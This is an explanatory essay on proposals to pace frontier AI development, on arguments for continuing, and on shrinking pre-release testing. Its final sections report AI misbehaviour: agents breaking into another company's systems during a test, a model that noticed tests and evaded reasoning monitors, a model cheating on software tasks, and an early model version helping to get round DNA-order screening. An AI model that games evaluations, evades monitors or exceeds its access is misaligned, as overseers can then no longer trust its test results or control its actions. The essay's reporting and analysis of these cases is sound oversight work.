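### How much would a waiting period slow AI down?

The waiting period is the most novel of the five principles. Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activity. At one end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and banning that would achieve little. At the other, a model might build its successor, which would build its own, with no human involved or able to follow what was happening. Amodei thinks that current AI can't do this but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it.

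Amodei suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would be narrow exceptions for work such as safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he likens the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own experiment is much shorter, at 14 days.

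Simple arithmetic gives an upper bound on the effect. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to develop and depends wholly on the previous one, so no capability research happens during the wait. Without a wait, a company would produce about 3.0 generations a year (365/120). A 14-day wait would lengthen each generation to 134 days and reduce this to 2.7 a year. A 90-day wait would reduce it to 1.7.

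The real effect would be smaller because older models keep working. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, and they can do a good deal themselves. Let *r* be the speed of research with the older model, as a fraction of its speed with the new one. A wait of *W* days then costs only (1 − *r*)*W* days. With invented values for *r*, the number of generations a year would be:

| Wait | No research during the wait (*r* = 0) | Half speed (*r* = 0.5) | 80% speed (*r* = 0.8) |
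|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The wait would barely slow companies if each model were only slightly better at research than the last, but it would slow them much more if each new model greatly sped up research, which is the situation Amodei fears. Companies might get around the rule, for instance by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as significantly more capable.

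Lifland's group used a more elaborate model and also found a modest effect. The group generously assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. This delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if a company kept to it throughout, caused delays of about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain, but even the longest delay falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Most of that time would have to come from direct limits on frontier development, or from a regulator willing to make the wait several times longer.

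### Who would set the pace?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that nobody was in a position to set the pace of development and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

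The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. They wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask anyone to do so yet, which is why people with quite different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms even before the government got involved.

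The same month, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI industry would provide most of the new body's funding, and independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

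The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* describes a possible body to which companies would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for skill in hacking and biology, and for signs that agents were deceiving people or trying to get around their safeguards. They would update the tests every quarter at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models might have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

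Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposed body with the federal agency Amodei prefers, which would be like the aviation regulator and could block a release from its first day. Hassabis's proposed body could probably start sooner and pay enough to attract experts. But a review before release doesn't address the risk from a model that a company is already using internally to build the next one. Embedded evaluators and the waiting period are better suited to that problem.

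Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would concern monitorability, or whether people can still see what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

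Altman and Brockman's proposal goes further than Amodei's plan in one respect, because it would limit even a perfectly aligned system. It is also much vaguer. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They gave governments no specific role. Without those details, the proposal relies on each company trusting its rivals to hold back.

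### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any capability limit needs a measure, and OpenAI has suggested perplexity, usually alongside other tests. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers take text the model did not see in training and record the probability *p* it gave each token that actually came next. They then average −ln *p* over the whole text. This average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

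On 22 November, Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for OpenAI's models. The middle column below shows them as perplexity, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
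| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities, which Pachocki says he cannot predict |

He proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he didn't suggest that range as the limit.

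Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that companies cut text into tokens differently. Longer tokens make each guess harder, so a model can get a worse score per token even if it predicts the whole passage equally well. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead. The choice of text is a bigger problem. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), and outsiders can't repeat the test. A model trained mostly on code would also score better on this sample than one trained mostly on novels, without necessarily being more intelligent. A public test would be fairer, but its text might end up in training data, and a model could then score well from memory.

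Even perfectly comparable perplexity scores would miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Perplexity measures the results of pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as roughly equal. Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small improvements close to it could bring large gains in ability.

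Perplexity may still be a better measure than the amount of computing used in training, which the Sanders–Casar bill uses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who preferred perplexity because much recent progress comes from using computing more efficiently. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step towards a common measure.

### Is it enough?

Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that laws were better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That is a little unfair, since Amodei was asking for a law. They disagree about what the law should forbid. Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei wants to let companies approach that point under supervision.

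Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that anyone would enforce it. The big companies already test their models before release, and a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little. He says that Anthropic has prepared one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. He also thinks the companies have not given embedded evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei's answer is to give the government power to block models, which would give the tests consequences but would not make them more accurate.

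The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the plan absurdly timid. He had compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and he had likened Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85.

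For Amodei, the whole purpose of slowing down is to have more time to learn where the dangers are. But Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become better at recognising tests. If he is right, how much a slowdown helps depends on whether researchers can use the extra time to find better methods.

### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

Other critics think Amodei's rules would favor Anthropic too much. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about the November essay, arguing that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then keep everyone else out.

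Critics also objected to a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices, because it would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that Congress should override state laws only narrowly and in return for a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the text. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft was nowhere near such a standard. Amodei's November essay is closer to what the critics wanted, since it leaves states free to go further in most areas.

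Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes this as an answer to the charge of capture. But a start-up that reached the frontier would lose the exemption and face the full cost of audits and evaluators, though by then it would already have spent heavily on computing. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok also argues against the charge, saying that real capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in the open and much of the public distrusts the industry.

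Expensive licences help established companies, but a waiting period or a ceiling on capabilities mainly restricts whoever has the best model and gives the others time to catch up. That would be a poor way for a leader to protect its position. But Anthropic could gain from the full package of rules, particularly if the law required rivals to do what Anthropic already does. That is a good reason for someone else to write the details, though the rules could still reduce the danger.

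### Who would control the regulator?

Le Pogam's other objection is harder to answer. He complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is slightly exaggerated, since Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure so that they can't make arbitrary or secret decisions, and Cimino said that Anthropic's draft was meant to have the Commerce Department ask a federal court before blocking a model. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

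Courts and procedures are much better at restraining a regulator that overuses its powers than at making a reluctant one act. The president appoints the heads of federal agencies, and Trump has promised not to stifle AI. Under such an administration, an agency with all the powers Amodei wants might approve every model and never lengthen the waiting period. State laws and lawsuits over harm would then have to provide most of the restraint, which makes the dispute over whether federal law may override them more important.

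## The case for carrying on

Opponents of a halt often conflate the claim that AI development isn't out of control with the claim that giving it up would fail or do harm even if it were. A person can hold either without the other. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, relies mainly on the first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears in 2000 but still rejected his remedy.

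### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case for the first claim is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in charge of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that it will change society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

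"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to change how they work. The last usually takes longest. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

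Narayanan and Kapoor care less about a system's intelligence than about its power to change the world. They think people can limit that power even if they can't be sure of the system's aims. Operators can monitor the system, give it access only to what a task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Organisations won't trust it with important decisions until it has done well on less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception by an AI as an engineering problem, which engineers are better placed to solve because they can look inside the system.

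The Hugging Face break-in fits this account poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm to come mainly from deploying AI, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives no protection against agents that an AI company is still testing. Still, OpenAI responded by restricting what its agents could reach, which is the sort of ordinary precaution the essay recommends.

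The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of the argument, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are speed limits on progress and that control can suffice without alignment. The disagreement is hardest to settle over AI that does AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of this research to grow gradually. Pachocki's account of OpenAI in 2026 is compatible with that, since automation explained only a smaller part of the acceleration, but the avalanche of advances he thinks possible in 2027 would not fit their view.

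Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters because an AI that could talk its supervisors into anything would defeat many of the proposed controls. They discount experiments in which an AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway.

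### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Many proposals for controlling AI are meant to limit who can obtain it, through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call this non-proliferation and prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Their favourite example is phishing. A marketer and a fraudster can both ask a model for the same persuasive email, so training the model to refuse either blocks honest users or fails to stop dishonest ones. Email filters and safer browsers work no matter who wrote the message. In biology, suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic material. Restricting AI to a few companies, by contrast, would make everyone depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one of them would affect users everywhere, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let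 worms spread widely in the 2000s.

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* extended the argument. It pointed out that slow adoption doesn't hold back criminals, who don't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Its case on misuse therefore rests on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. It estimated that non-proliferation gains a few months at most, because freely available models are only that far behind the best ones. To gain more time, governments would have to control more and more of what researchers may publish and companies may sell.

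They also admitted that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not good at any of this. That is a serious practical weakness. If hospitals and power companies are slow to repair their defences, a few months' warning is worth having.

Resilience also can't help with a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the matter. But nothing the astronomers did while observing the asteroid affected its path, whereas AI companies keep building more capable systems while researchers investigate. The need for more evidence is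 therefore at least as good a reason to slow down as to carry on.

### Zuckerberg, Huang and LeCun

*Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) describes a September 2026 post in which Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful. He said that trustworthy models will win customers because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions, and that companies are also liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. He also urged companies to devote most of their computing power to products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and said Meta had committed to this.

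Customers will punish a company whose product fails them, but they have less reason to punish it for harming someone else. Liability partly addresses this, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also oppose drastic restrictions, are less confident in markets than Zuckerberg. They point out that companies in mining, meatpacking and steamboats cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They think safety has been a commercial advantage in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. But Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator took away its licence.

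Huang calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. According to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, he told a conference in September that market forces already keep companies in check and that new laws aren't really necessary. He said companies should run as fast as they can, but stop if they feel that a product or the company itself is out of control. The Korean report *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"* (정, 2026) recounts that he considers safety an engineering problem that good testing can manage, and that he says companies can hold back whatever they haven't shown to be safe. However, the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing.

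Huang also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that he thinks predictions of doom lack a scientific basis, and notes that Nvidia profits directly from the spread of AI. That doesn't make him wrong, but if there is no scientific basis for estimating the risk, his figure of zero has none either. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that existing estimates of the risk lack any real foundation.

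Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and left Meta to found his own company, doubts that the leading companies are close to anything so dangerous. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Such models learn mostly from text, but LeCun thinks a truly intelligent system needs an internal model of the physical world so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan.

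If LeCun is right, AGI may be much further off than the companies claim. But an AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to break into a company's computers. LeCun is also trying to build human-level AI using his own approach, so a ban aimed at large language models might not cover the research he expects to succeed.

### The replies to Joy

The second claim, that relinquishment would fail or backfire, is older. Most of the arguments appeared within a year of Joy's essay.

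Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, thought a ban would only remove the most responsible developers. The Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If 99.99% of people complied, the remaining 0.01% would develop the technology.

The philosopher Max More agreed in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value, and he compared giving them up unilaterally to disarming unilaterally. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves. He also considered it unethical to hold back possible cures while disease and ageing kill people every day. He wrote that he might reject relinquishment even if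 it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. He is entitled to take that risk for himself, but his preference is a poor reason to impose it on people who would rather survive.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, took the more moderate position of favouring "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs but keep the field. He thought a ban on a whole field such as nanotechnology would drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on it. He also thought nanotechnology would be hard to separate from the rest of technology, since it grew out of a general trend towards smaller devices. He supported a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also described a design in which machines would have to fetch the instructions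 for copying themselves from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be giving up specific practices, such as letting models build their successors without human involvement. That is much closer to Amodei's plan than to Joy's. Kurzweil took comfort from the record of computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. But antivirus companies could learn from each new virus, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to get only one attempt at superintelligence.

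In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that governments couldn't verify a ban on AGI, since researchers could write the software almost anywhere, without the conspicuous plants and materials that nuclear weapons require. No government could then trust its rivals to comply, so he wanted the United States to support research on safe AI instead. His argument looks weaker now that the largest training runs fill enormous data centres.

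### Does a partial ban achieve nothing?

The same change weakens Merkle's claim, because he was thinking of technologies that a small group could develop. With a thousandth of the chips it used for Astra, OpenAI would have produced a much weaker model, not the same model a little later.

A small developer would have to wait until the cost of training came down. Suppose a dangerous system costs *C* to train when the leading companies could first afford it, the holdouts can spend only a fraction *f* of that, and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year. The holdouts can then afford it after ln(1/*f*)/ln(*k*) years. With invented values:

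| Holdouts' budget, as a share of the cost | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 8.4 years | 22.7 years |

The last row uses Merkle's own figure of 0.01%. In that row, a ban that he would call completely ineffective causes a delay of more than eight years. The slower fall in cost is also plausible, because the companies that stopped would no longer be finding cheaper ways to train models.

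The calculation assumes that the holdouts' budget stays the same. A large state could increase its spending, and if it were only months behind, a ban that left it out might delay development by only those months. So who stays out matters far more than what percentage complies. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months is for a situation in which the leaders keep advancing and others follow close behind. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to make the next advances themselves.

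Merkle is still right that a partial ban changes who builds the system. If the developers who carry on are more reckless than those who stop, the extra years have to be useful enough to outweigh the added risk. For people who think every developer would fail equally, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, it hardly matters who builds the system, and the delay is only a benefit.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, many people who died during a delay would otherwise have lived. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make the dangers of superintelligence known, turns this argument into a calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

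He first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

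which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom likens the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise prove fatal.

The figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33% (1 − 40/60). If ordinary medicine stopped ageing first, people would have 1,400 years with or without superintelligence, and the only reason left to take any risk would be a better quality of life.

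The calculation also counts only people already alive. Bostrom adopts this limit deliberately and doesn't claim that it is the whole of morality. Someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent will accept far less risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers to humanity's survival during a delay, and found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit also objected that people alive now want things besides more years of good life, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours haste, and that governments already put present citizens well ahead of distant generations.

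A choice between now and never is also unrealistic. In Bostrom's next model, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk at the start, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the present death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. The formula gives these waits:

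| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting makes little sense if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it quickly. Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 25%. If disaster meant everyone's death, that chance would justify waiting about 2.8 years at the 10% rate and 2.9 years at the 50% rate. So even a model that ignores future generations can support a longer delay than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

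Bostrom thinks the best time for a delay is after developers have built a system capable of AGI but before they fully deploy it, because they could then study the system itself. He would move quickly until then. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom's plan requires the system to stay under control while researchers study it, and a company ahead of its rivals to be willing to wait.

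The argument that delaying AI would lead to many deaths is also hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a normal technology. If new tools take decades to change medicine, a year's delay in AI research will lead to far fewer than 62 million deaths. Opponents of slowing down therefore have trouble claiming both that AI will bring miracle cures soon and that the transition will be slow and manageable.

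### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

If governments only stopped companies from training larger models, chip makers would still make better chips and researchers would still find more efficient methods. When the pause ended, companies could use all of these improvements at once. Bostrom lists this stock of unused progress, called an overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire. People would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. In an extreme case, the pause might last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, and then nobody could control them.

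The longer the pause, the larger the jump. If chips and methods together became four times as effective each year, they would improve 64-fold (4³) during a three-year pause and by about 17% during Anthropic's six-week delay. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against pacing.

The first new model after a long pause would not necessarily be more advanced than it would have been by then without the pause. The danger is that it would arrive suddenly. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models, so less hardware would pile up.

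Governments could also include hardware and methods in the pause, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. They propose a worldwide ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. That would deal with most of the overhang, but it would have considerable drawbacks. Chip factories also supply hospitals, phones and weather forecasters, and a ban on research into algorithms would restrict what people may investigate and publish as well as what they may build. Enforcers would need much more power over ordinary science, and Bostrom worries that a control apparatus strong enough for a pause could push the world in a more totalitarian direction.

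## Are models released faster than they can be tested?

Huang and Zuckerberg's case for continuing AI development depends on companies finding out how a model behaves and holding it back if it behaves badly. Some testers say they no longer have time to test models properly. Release dates are public, but companies seldom publish how long testers get with each model.

### How often a new model takes the lead

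Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into one index of ability and tracks which model leads it. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to lead the index from then to June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures slightly overstate the turnover, because Epoch counts even a tiny rise in the top score as a change of leader. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro took the lead from the company's own GPT-5 by half a point, which is well within the margin of error. OpenAI's o1 had earlier taken the lead from o1-mini, also an OpenAI model.

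Releases became even more frequent in autumn 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president called a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The later dates below come from OpenAI's list of releases and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

| Date | Some of the models released | Company | Type |
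|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Flagship |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI | Cheaper models |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Cheaper model |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Efficient frontier model |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | Fast model for operating computers |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Flagship, in two versions |
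| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Flagship |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Cheaper model |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Flagship |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | Flagship and cheaper model |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Between Hydrogen and Carbon |

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in the year to 18 November. The yearly total is about one a week, though many were cheaper versions of a flagship. OpenAI's flagship, Astra, went from version 6 to version 6.2 in 75 days.

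A company can release models often and still test each one for a long time. If it released a model every seven weeks, it could test each one for six months by testing three or four at a time. But testing for that long would delay each release by months, which gives a company with close rivals a reason to test for less time.

The date when a model's training data ends gives a rough upper limit on how long its developer could test the finished model before release. TecAdmin lists that date as 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. OpenAI therefore had at most six months to test the finished model, and probably much less, because it also had to complete the training in that time.

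### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models told the *Financial Times* that testing times had shrunk. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises their account. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a much more capable model. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". The sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

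Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The sources were anonymous and may have been the testers with the most to complain about. But the discovery two months into GPT-4's testing is hard to dismiss, because a test lasting a few days would probably have missed it.

Testers made similar complaints in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. Some said they were getting days with a model where they used to get weeks. Outside researchers also often had to share one connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reached before their time was up. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, traced these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

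SecureBio is a non-profit that tests whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for its work on the model. SecureBio's staff got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI their first findings four days later. They received updated versions on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the release. They had 18 days in all, but only a week with the versions closest to the final product.

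They still found a serious fault. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio asks models to help get round the screening. OpenAI's models should refuse, and separate programs called classifiers should block the exchange if they don't. With the classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every time, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

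With the classifiers on, every version had blocked the requests, so the public might never have been exposed. But SecureBio points out that users can sometimes trick classifiers, and that companies switch them off for trusted customers. The case shows that a short test can be useful, and that OpenAI was still changing the model's safeguards late in the process.

### Why good tests are harder to make

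More testing time would help less if the tests were becoming obsolete. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to break into. The institute had planted a route for the attacker to find in earlier tests, but not in this one. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on every attempt it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' defences against misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so a member of the public could not have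 got the same attack just by asking for it.

Twelve attempts at the median price cost about $2,000, very little compared with five months of specialists' work. Once a model succeeds every time, the test can't measure how much more it can do, or whether the next model is better. The institute thinks these models can probably do more than it measured.

METR has run into the same limit. It measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours, and it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. To measure better models, METR needs longer tasks, and somebody has to write each one and measure how long people take to do it.

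Some tests also need expensive materials. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, for a harder test of hacking skill, in which models would exploit flaws that nobody had made public. Canal told Axios that he would have to buy such flaws on the open market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

### Models that notice the test

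A model that recognises a test can produce a misleading result even on a well-designed task. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a discussion of "metagaming", or reasoning about how one is being assessed.

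Cheating also makes a model's skill harder to measure. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. Testers who miss the cheating overestimate the model's skill, while those who count every such attempt as a failure may underestimate what it could do without cheating.

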